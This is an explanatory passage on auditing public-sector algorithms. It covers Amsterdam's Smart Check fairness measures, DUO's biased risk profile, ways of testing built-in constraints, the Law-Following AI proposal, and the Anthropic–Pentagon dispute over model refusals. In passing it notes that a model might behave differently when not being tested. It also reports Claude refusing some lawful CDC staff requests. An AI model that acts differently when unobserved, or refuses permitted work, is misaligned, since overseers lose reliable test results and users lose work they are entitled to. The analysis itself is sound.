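Biased labels also distort the audit. Suppose a model flags 100 people from one group, and 40 of them did nothing wrong. If investigators are harsh with that group and wrongly find fault with 10 of the 40, the records will show only 30 mistakes. The model appears more accurate for this group because investigators treated its members unfairly. No statistic calculated from those records will reveal the problem. The auditor would need a second opinion on a sample of cases from reviewers who cannot see which group each person belongs to.

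### Five ways to compare groups

If an auditor accepts the labels, every comparison starts from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by what the model predicted and what turned out to be true. A true positive (TP) is a flagged person who warranted investigation, and a false positive (FP) is a flagged person who did not. A false negative (FN) is an unflagged person who warranted investigation, and a true negative (TN) is an unflagged person who did not. Lighthouse Reports' figures for Smart Check's first version, scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group, are as follows.

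| | Dutch, flagged | Dutch, not flagged | Non-Dutch, flagged | Non-Dutch, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted investigation | 209 (TP) | 261 (FN) | 354 (TP) | 243 (FN) |
| Did not | 137 (FP) | 393 (TN) | 177 (FP) | 226 (TN) |

Each common fairness measure is a different fraction of these counts, where N is everyone in the group.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
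| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / N | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | FP / N | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 44.4% | 59.2% |

A system meets "statistical parity" (or demographic parity) if it flags an equal share of each group. Smart Check flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants, and its false positive share and false positive rate were also higher for non-Dutch applicants. But its false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that its flags were wrong more often when the applicant was Dutch.

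The false positive share is the percentage of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged, while the false positive rate counts only applicants who did nothing to warrant investigation. The two are easy to confuse, and Lighthouse Reports sometimes writes "rate" for both. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged when measured by share (17.68 per cent against 13.70 per cent), and 70 per cent more likely when measured by rate (43.88 per cent against 25.86 per cent).

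### Why the measures conflict

These measures are tied together by arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that truly warrants investigation. The group then contains p × N such people, and the model catches a fraction TPR of them:

TP = TPR × p × N

Among the people it flags, a fraction FDR are mistakes and the remaining 1 − FDR are correct, so

FP / TP = FDR / (1 − FDR)

Multiplying the two lines gives the number of false positives:

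FP = [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR × p × N

The false positive rate divides this by the number of people who do not warrant investigation, (1 − p) × N:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

In Amsterdam's figures, p was 0.470 for Dutch and 0.597 for non-Dutch applicants. The formula gives 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 25.9 per cent for Dutch applicants and 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 43.9 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. Both results match the published rates, but because the formula holds for any confusion matrix, this confirms only that the published figures are consistent with one another.

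If p differs between two groups, the first factor differs too, and at least one of the other three quantities must differ to compensate. If the city had matched the FPR and TPR for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch levels, the false discovery rate would have been 28.2 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 39.6 per cent for Dutch applicants, so flags would have been wrong more often for Dutch applicants. A model that never made a mistake would avoid this conflict, but it would flag 47 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other, and so fail statistical parity.

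The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017 in a study of risk scores for defendants, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result around the same time. The identity explains how a tool's supplier and its critics can both cite correct figures and still disagree about whether the tool is fair.

However, the value of p comes from the labels. If investigators found fault with non-Dutch applicants too readily, the true difference between the groups was smaller than the gap between 47 and 60 per cent, and the conflict was smaller too. Both percentages are also far above the share of cases that caseworkers normally flagged, which was about 7 per cent. They resemble the rate in the training data, where more than half of the cases carried the label, so they are weak evidence about ordinary applicants.

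### Amsterdam's choice

The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups. It argued that the false discovery rate was more about the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also more practical, because an agency can calculate it by investigating only the people it flagged, while the false positive rate requires knowing the truth about people nobody investigated.

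The false positive share can hide unequal treatment of people who did nothing wrong. It equals (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the proportion of a group's applications that contain faults and FPR is the group's false positive rate. If non-Dutch applicants had the same false positive share as Dutch applicants, 13.70 per cent, their false positive rate would still be 34.0 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with a faultless application would therefore still be about a third more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch applicant with one.

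The right measure also depends on what the system does to people. In Smart Check, a false positive was someone who was wrongly flagged and faced an investigation. In AMAS, it was someone the model wrongly expected to find work, who could therefore miss out on support. The opposite error cost the employment service money. Achterhold and colleagues tested AMAS on data about young job seekers in Vienna and found that it tended to wrongly place women in the group with good prospects, which had low priority for help. An audit that checked only for errors that cost the agency money would have missed this.

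In 2022 the city ran the first Smart Check model on about a year of recent applications, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few agencies do, and found that they were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

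### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose, for simplicity, that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy". Analysts can count each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each labelled Western case as 1.25, then swap these weights for the unlabelled cases. Each group then has a weighted count of 50 labelled cases in 100, and the model is less likely to learn to treat traits common among non-Western applicants as signs that a case needs investigation.

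On the test data, reweighting by nationality gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the reweighting did not protect combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background.

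Smart Check then handled nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports and the Pulitzer Center (the city's Algorithm Register gives April to July). The bias reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the city had intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right ones.

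Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low, because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than real life does. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. Nobody has established why the bias reversed, though chance may have contributed. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men and 36.6 per cent of the women, the same relative gap of 22 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 200. Whatever the cause, equal results on past data did not carry over to new applicants, which is one reason to keep monitoring a system after launch.

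In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. He has a point, because the caseworkers could not have passed de Koning's test either. A fairer test would have compared the model and the caseworkers on the same applications, but the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker figures for those months. The public register now lists the system as out of use, but the entry still includes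 claims the city made before the results, including that the model selects cases better than staff do.

Privacy law also limited the outside check. The city could not share individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned totals. The reruns did not fully reproduce the city's own earlier results, though Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

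### Does improving one measure always worsen another?

The identity shows that when p differs between groups, the gaps cannot all be zero, but it does not prevent all of them from shrinking together. The arithmetic therefore does not support the lesson Lighthouse Reports draws from the case, which is that when p differs, reducing bias on one measure will "invariably" increase it on another.

Suppose better data let Smart Check catch 80 more problem applications per 1,000 Dutch applicants and wrongly flag 27 fewer people per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, with everything else unchanged. The gaps between the groups would change as follows, in percentage points.

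| Measure | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 7.8 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 11.4 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 2.2 |

Every gap shrinks, and the model becomes more accurate for both groups. Trade-offs become unavoidable once an agency has run out of such improvements and can only shift errors from one group to another. Amsterdam predictably ran into a trade-off with reweighting, which adds no new information about applicants. Even then, the loss of accuracy can be small. Achterhold and colleagues tried several methods of reducing bias in AMAS and found that most made it fairer with only a modest drop in performance. An agency that claims a gap is mathematically unavoidable should therefore have to show that it has tried to make the model more accurate for the group that fares worse.

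### Testing when nobody recorded the groups

Amsterdam could compare nationalities because it had them on file. Many agencies do not record ethnicity or migration background, and EU data protection law restricts collecting such data. The AI Act allows an exception where collecting it is strictly necessary for detecting bias, but lawyers are unsure how the two laws apply together.

DUO was in this position in 2023, when journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had defended against accusations of grant misuse had a migration background. That was a strong warning, but students who hire a lawyer may differ from the other accused students. DUO's risk profile used a simple formula with three criteria, giving higher scores to students who were in vocational education, were younger, or lived closer to their parents. Officials then worked through the list of scored students and chose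 whom to visit at home.

Algorithm Audit had no data on students' origin for its first report, in February 2024. It confirmed that the formula did not use migration background directly, and it checked the three criteria against random samples of 387 and 293 students. Certain distances were linked to misuse, but the evidence for education and age was too weak or inconsistent to justify using them. The foundation left open the legal question of whether the profile was discriminatory. On 1 March, the government apologised for indirect discrimination, before anyone had measured the effect by origin.

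Statistics Netherlands made that measurement possible by matching records from DUO with its own data on where students and their parents were born. It returned only totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, so the auditors never saw any individual's origin. They requested totals for 1,401 groups across five years. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares the make-up of the student group at each step to show where it changed.

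| Step in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Classed as high-risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Received a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to be classed as high-risk, 6.2 times as likely to be picked for a visit, and 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing. The last figure compares false positives as a share of everyone in each group.

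Education and distance acted as proxies for origin. In the lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3 per cent of students had a non-European background, against 13.2 per cent at university. Age had the opposite effect, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and the profile gave older students lower scores, but this did not cancel out the effect of education and distance.

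The officials' choices added more bias than the formula did. In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to be classed as high-risk (0.9 times), partly because DUO did not know where many of their parents lived and so gave those students no score. They were still 3.6 times as likely to be picked for a check, so an auditor who examined only the formula would have missed most of the disparity. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and pointed to their working instructions, which, for example, excluded student housing from visits. But the consultancy PwC reported that DUO staff in 2010 mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

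The totals can also support the opposite conclusion. They imply that about 40 per cent of visits to students with a non-European background found no misuse, compared with about 83 per cent of visits to everyone else. By this measure, called the false discovery rate, the process was harder on the other students. Algorithm Audit concluded that the data could not show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often, because officials had not picked students at random and nobody could check whether inspectors judged both groups alike during visits. The random sample from 2014 avoided the selection problem, but it contained only about 14 cases of misuse, too few to divide by origin.

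The statistics office also does not identify the grandchildren of migrants in its data on origin, so the auditors could not tell how DUO treated them. Amnesty International argues in *Netherlands*, its briefing on the case, that the profile also discriminated by socio-economic status, which the auditors had no data to test.

Few auditors can have a statistics office match records for them. Holstege and colleagues, some of whom worked at Algorithm Audit, therefore tried a method that needs no data on protected groups. They used a clustering program that repeatedly split the students by the three criteria to find clusters that DUO had classed as high-risk at very different rates. They then tested the differences on a fifth of the data, which they had set aside. They used the high-risk classification rather than actual misuse because DUO had reviewed only 3,179 students.

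The program divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters, in which DUO had classed 3, 19 and 50 per cent of students as high-risk. Using the official totals afterwards, the researchers estimated that 10, 17 and 41 per cent of the students in these clusters had a non-European background. The cluster that DUO flagged most often therefore also had the highest estimated share of these students.

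This result is weaker than it may seem, because the program sorted students by the same three criteria that DUO used to score them. It was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents scored high, which anyone could have seen from the formula. The link with migration came from the official totals. The method is more useful for a model too complex to read, where an auditor can use it to choose which people to look at more closely. The researchers present it as a starting point for experts, who must still judge whether a disparity is unlawful.

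DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned the agency in those years that the criteria might be biased.

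## How are constraints built into a system, and who decides on them?

DUO left migration background out of its risk formula, but other criteria in the formula partly stood in for it. Besides leaving out an input, developers can build in constraints by writing legal rules into the code, limiting what a model learns, blocking certain requests, or restricting the data and tools that a system can access. Each kind of constraint needs a different test, and the people who can remove it differ too.

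| Constraint | How to test it | What a pass shows | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded input | Read the list of inputs; try to guess the missing fact from the others | The model does not use that fact directly | Developers, by retraining |
| Hard-coded rule | Enter cases just inside and just outside the rule | The code follows the rule as written | Anyone who can change the code or settings |
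| Limit set in training | Measure the gap between groups on new cases | The gap was within the limit for those cases | Whoever retrains the model or moves its threshold |
| Trained behaviour | Send requests the model should refuse, and others it should accept | How rarely it fails on requests of that kind | The supplier, or anyone else who can retrain the model |
| Filter | Count harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked | Error rates for those requests | Whoever runs the servers |
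| Limit on tools and data | Attempt a forbidden action from the system's own account | That route is closed | The system's administrators |
| Contract term | Compare the term with records of use | The recorded uses complied | The parties to the contract |

### Inputs and rules

An auditor can confirm an exclusion in minutes by reading the list of inputs. It takes longer to find out whether the other inputs reveal the excluded fact. One method is to train a second model to guess that fact from the remaining inputs. If the second model does much better than chance, as it would have with DUO's formula, the inputs contain proxies that the first model can use.

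Hard-coded rules are the easiest constraint to test thoroughly. Suppose a rule bars a system from recommending detention for anyone under 18. A tester can enter one person who turns 18 today and another who turns 18 tomorrow, and check that the rule protects only the second. If a program depends on ten yes-or-no facts, the tester can try all 1,024 combinations. With 30 such facts there are more than a billion, so the tester has to choose which to run. These tests check only that the code follows the rule, so Robodebt would have passed even though its rule was unlawful.

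The owner of a system can also change a rule after it has passed. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, which is separate from the "Hurricane Score" it retired this year. The tool rates people ICE arrests on how likely they are to abscond and how dangerous they are, and recommends what to do with them. An officer then decides. In 2017 ICE altered the tool so that it could no longer recommend release, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued over the agency's practices in 2020. Before the change, ICE's New York office released about 47 per cent of the people it rated low-risk. Over roughly the next two years, it released about 3 per cent.

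Those figures do not show how much of the fall the software caused, because officers were also working under a harsher enforcement policy. A study of how well the risk scores predicted absconding could have missed the change to the software, because ICE had altered the step that turns a score into a recommendation. Auditors would have caught it with a much simpler test, in which they entered a person with the lowest possible risk and checked whether the tool could still recommend release.

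### A limit set in training

A model that learns from past cases normally has one goal, to make as few errors as possible. Developers can add a limit on how differently it treats two groups. Let θ stand for the model's weights, Error(θ) for its share of wrong predictions, and Gap(θ) for the difference between the two groups' false positive rates. The developers choose a maximum gap, ε, and look for the weights that

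minimise Error(θ) subject to Gap(θ) ≤ ε

Training software often handles this more easily as a penalty:

minimise Error(θ) + λ × max(0, Gap(θ) − ε)

The second term is zero while the gap stays within the limit. Beyond the limit, every extra point adds a penalty, and λ sets its size. If λ is too low, a model that exceeds the limit can still score better overall than one that stays within it. Suppose ε is 5 percentage points and training has produced three candidates.

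| Candidate | Error | Gap | Total with λ = 0.2 | Total with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12 points | 0.214 | 0.340 |
| B | 21% | 6 points | 0.212 | 0.230 |
| C | 22% | 4 points | 0.220 | 0.220 |

Only C is within the limit, but with λ at 0.2, B has the lowest total and is selected. C is selected only when λ is above 1. An agency can therefore deploy a model with a gap of 6 points and truthfully say that it trained the model with a fairness constraint of 5. Amsterdam's reweighting of its training data was looser still, since it set no maximum gap.

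Most training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, but a false positive rate changes in jumps as people cross the threshold. Developers therefore substitute an approximation based on the scores. The approximate gap can be within the limit when the real one is not, so an auditor should recalculate the real gap on new cases, at the threshold the agency actually uses.

Even then the answer is uncertain. If the auditor has data on 1,000 people in each group who did nothing wrong, and the model flags about a quarter of them, the measured gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points. A measured gap of 3 points would pass a limit of 5, although the true gap could be nearly 7. The agency can also undo the limit without retraining the model by moving the threshold, which changes both groups' error rates and usually the gap between them.

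### Behaviour trained from a written specification

Suppliers describe the behaviour they want from a language model in ordinary prose, because nobody can write a formula for everything it should refuse to do. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers described one way of turning such a document into behaviour, called "constitutional AI". A model drafts an answer to a difficult request, criticises the draft using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and a second round of training rewards the kind of answer it preferred. Both rounds adjust the model's weights, but an auditor can't read the weights to find out whether a particular sentence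 of the document took effect, and has to test the model's behaviour instead.

Such a test can only show how high the failure rate is likely to be at most. If a model fails on a fraction f of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tries is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when f is roughly 3/n. So after 3,000 requests without a failure, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. An agency that sends a million similar requests a year could still see up to about 1,000 failures. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

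A model can also fail by refusing requests it should fulfill, and an audit that sends only harmful requests would miss this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes an example from 2025. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the staff's requests. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners on a fix, and the court saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

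### Filters, permissions and contracts

A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it, so the operator can tighten it or switch it off without changing the model. Two versions of the same product can therefore have very different protection. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a monitor that records a risk score for each request. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. An auditor who tested the commercial version would learn little about the filter in the government one.

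Filters also produce many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly blocks 950 and wrongly blocks 9,990, so about nine blocks in ten are mistakes. An agency whose staff often run into these mistakes has a practical reason to turn the filter off.

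Limits on tools and data don't depend on how the model behaves. If an agent's account can read benefit records but not change them, no instruction to the agent will make that account change one. Passing a test of these limits is therefore stronger evidence than passing a test of trained behaviour. But the test covers only the route the tester tried, and an agent that cannot stop a payment itself may still be able to email an official who can stop it.

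Logging doesn't prevent anything by itself, but it lets someone find out afterwards what the system did. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for US federal agencies. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require suppliers to provide a summary of the steps between a request and its answer, the reasons for sending a request to one model rather than another, and links to the material behind an answer. A summary is weaker evidence than a full record because an auditor has to trust whatever produced the summary.

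Contract terms are the only limits in the table that may have no software to enforce them. Anthropic, for example, had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the Pentagon and could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone told it.

### Should AI refuse unlawful orders?

The agency that uses the system controls most of these constraints, which is a weakness if the agency itself wants to break the law. As a remedy, a group of legal scholars led by Cullen O'Keefe proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. The group uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their principals regardless of the law.

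The proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency. A human employee who breaks the law on an employer's orders remains responsible for it, and so has a reason to refuse. Software has no such reason unless someone designs it in. O'Keefe and his colleagues would therefore give AI agents legal duties without legal rights, and also hold the people who build and direct them liable. For high-risk uses, particularly in government, they would require a check before deployment that the system meets a set standard of compliance. They also suggest treating as void any administrative act that an AI agent brings about unlawfully.

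O'Keefe and his colleagues prefer law to ethics as a standard partly because laws come out of a public political process, while a few companies choose the values in a model specification. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the legal side is feasible and points out that Spanish law already lets the authorities fine investment funds that are not legal persons. But she finds no technical argument for the claim that training a model to follow the law is easier than training it to follow values. O'Keefe and his colleagues concede that current methods cannot reliably produce law-following systems.

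Her other objection concerns what it means to follow the law. Suppose a statute forbids holding anyone for more than 72 hours without a hearing. An agent that follows the letter of the law could release people after 71 hours and have them arrested again as they leave. To follow its spirit, the agent would have to work out the limit's purpose, and in Hernandez Delgado's view that brings back the contested value judgements that law was supposed to replace.

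Someone also has to interpret the law before the system can follow it. If the agency's lawyers do, the system will refuse only what the agency already considers illegal, so it would not have stopped Robodebt. If the supplier does, a private company's reading of public law determines what officials may do. If the model does, it would apply any misreading to every case at once, before a court had considered the point. Kolt (2026) adds in *Superintelligence and Law* that governments and courts already use AI to help draft, interpret and enforce law. A model could therefore influence the rules meant to restrain it.

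Where the law is unclear, the system can refuse, go ahead or ask a person. The choice between the first two depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that an order is unlawful, U the harm of carrying out an unlawful order, and R the harm of refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm when

p > R / (R + U)

If detaining someone unlawfully is nine times as bad as delaying a lawful detention, the system should refuse whenever the chance that a detention is unlawful exceeds 10 per cent. Few agencies would accept a system that cautious, and they would dispute the figure of nine. Having the system ask a person avoids the calculation, but it returns the decision to the agency that gave the order.

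A narrower version of the proposal seems easier to defend. The system would refuse only orders that clearly break settled law, such as an order to falsify a record, and would refer everything else to someone outside the chain of command. Testers could write cases with agreed answers for these refusals. But the system would do little about disputed practices, such as the income averaging in Robodebt, which remained in dispute for years.

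### Anthropic's two exclusions

Suppliers sometimes disagree with government about how their models should be used, and in 2026 one such disagreement reached the courts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, allowing, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

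In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

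On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were contradictory, since they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

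### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The first statute is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a military system, and the court held that Anthropic did not fit that description. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

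Much of the ruling depended on what a supplier can do to a model after delivery. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter it in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a deployed model. The model also could not change by itself, since its weights stay fixed until someone installs a new model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and ultimately relied on its lack of trust in the company.

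On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (No. 26-1049). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority reasoned that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation.

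The two courts were partly looking at different layers of constraint. The California ruling dealt at length with Anthropic's lack of access to Claude once it is in use, while the appeals court gave weight to restrictions built into the model before delivery. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the government's concern as one about "undisclosed guardrails" in the product, and showing that Anthropic lacks access after delivery does not answer that concern.

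Testing partly answers this question. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, and the California court noted that the government had not explained why this was inadequate. Such tests can reveal refusals in the tasks that testers try, but they cannot prove that there are no others, just as 3,000 clean answers do not prove a failure rate of zero. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's hearing in May. That description is fair, but it applies equally to the models of suppliers that agreed to the Pentagon's terms. At the same hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, said that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular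 overreach".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

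### A clause against refusals

GSA's draft clause, dated February 2026, would have written a similar position into federal AI contracts generally. It gave agencies a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

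This would have removed some layers of constraint more completely than others. A usage policy like Anthropic's would have had no force, and a supplier probably could not have kept a filter that blocked lawful requests under company policy. A model trained to refuse certain tasks would also have broken the rule, but its supplier would have had no duty to fix it, because GSA specified that suppliers need not retrain a model or alter its weights. The draft also did not define "discretionary", so a supplier that refused a task because its model does it badly could have argued that this was an engineering matter.

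When placing an order, an agency and a supplier could agree to revise the part of the clause that banned refusals, but they could not revise the section on "unbiased AI" this way.

The unbiased AI principles require a system to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", the only example the principles give. Suppliers had to make commercial efforts to comply. If an agency ended a contract because the supplier had not followed the principles, the supplier would have to pay the reasonable costs of taking the system out of service.

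An auditor can test for truthfulness by asking questions with known answers. Neutrality is much harder to test, because the draft contained no measure of it and people who disagree about politics also disagree about which answers are neutral. Even a supplier that trained a fraud model to keep the gap between ethnic groups below 5 points, as described above, could not be sure whether an official would see that limit as good engineering or as an ideological judgement.

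The draft gave agencies access that auditors often lack. Officials could run automated tests on the deployed system at any time, using means the supplier had to provide, and could demand the documents they needed for an impact assessment. But the government did not have to disclose its tests or methods. This secrecy keeps suppliers from tuning a model to the test questions, but it also prevents suppliers and the public from checking whether the questions are fair.

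GSA then revised the draft. In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to parts of it, including the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Around 1 October, GSA issued the clause as a "regulation deviation", which let it use the text before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The version in force therefore differs from the February wording, which indicates what GSA first wanted.

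### Who should set the limits?

The first argument for leaving the decision to elected government is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither chose Anthropic's directors. A company allowed to forbid surveillance could later forbid tax enforcement or border control, and an agency with several suppliers would have to follow each company's rules. The appeals court's majority took this view when it wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

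Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He also objects, on practical grounds, to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't then be sure what they will be able to do. As an example, the Pentagon stated that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but having to call a company in the middle of a battle would still be a serious drawback.

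One argument for letting suppliers set constraints is that they know their own models. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave". A supplier can state limits without claiming authority over the customer's operations, just as a manufacturer can state a crane's maximum load without claiming authority over the building site. Suppliers are also ordinarily free to turn down work, and that right means little if the customer can respond by cutting them off from other customers. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

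"All lawful uses" also offers less protection than it seems to. Officials are the first to decide what is lawful, and a court may take years to correct them or may never hear about the practice. Accountability through elections is a stronger argument for limits that a legislature has debated than for an agency's private reading of its own powers.

Anthropic's two exclusions have different justifications. The exclusion of autonomous weapons rests largely on a claim about reliability, which an independent body could test by comparing how often Claude and humans identify targets wrongly. If Claude did well enough, that reason would no longer apply. The exclusion of surveillance rests mainly on a view about what the law should forbid, which no test of the model can settle. The government has a stronger claim to decide on surveillance, provided that Congress makes the decision. A statute would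 bind every agency and supplier and give auditors a public criterion to check against. A ban in one company's contract lasts only until the customer finds a supplier without one, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many to choose from.

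## How would a continuous audit work?

Test results may not hold once a system is in use, as happened with Amsterdam's Smart Check. A continuous audit keeps checking the system during use, so that someone can correct a fault before it affects many more people.

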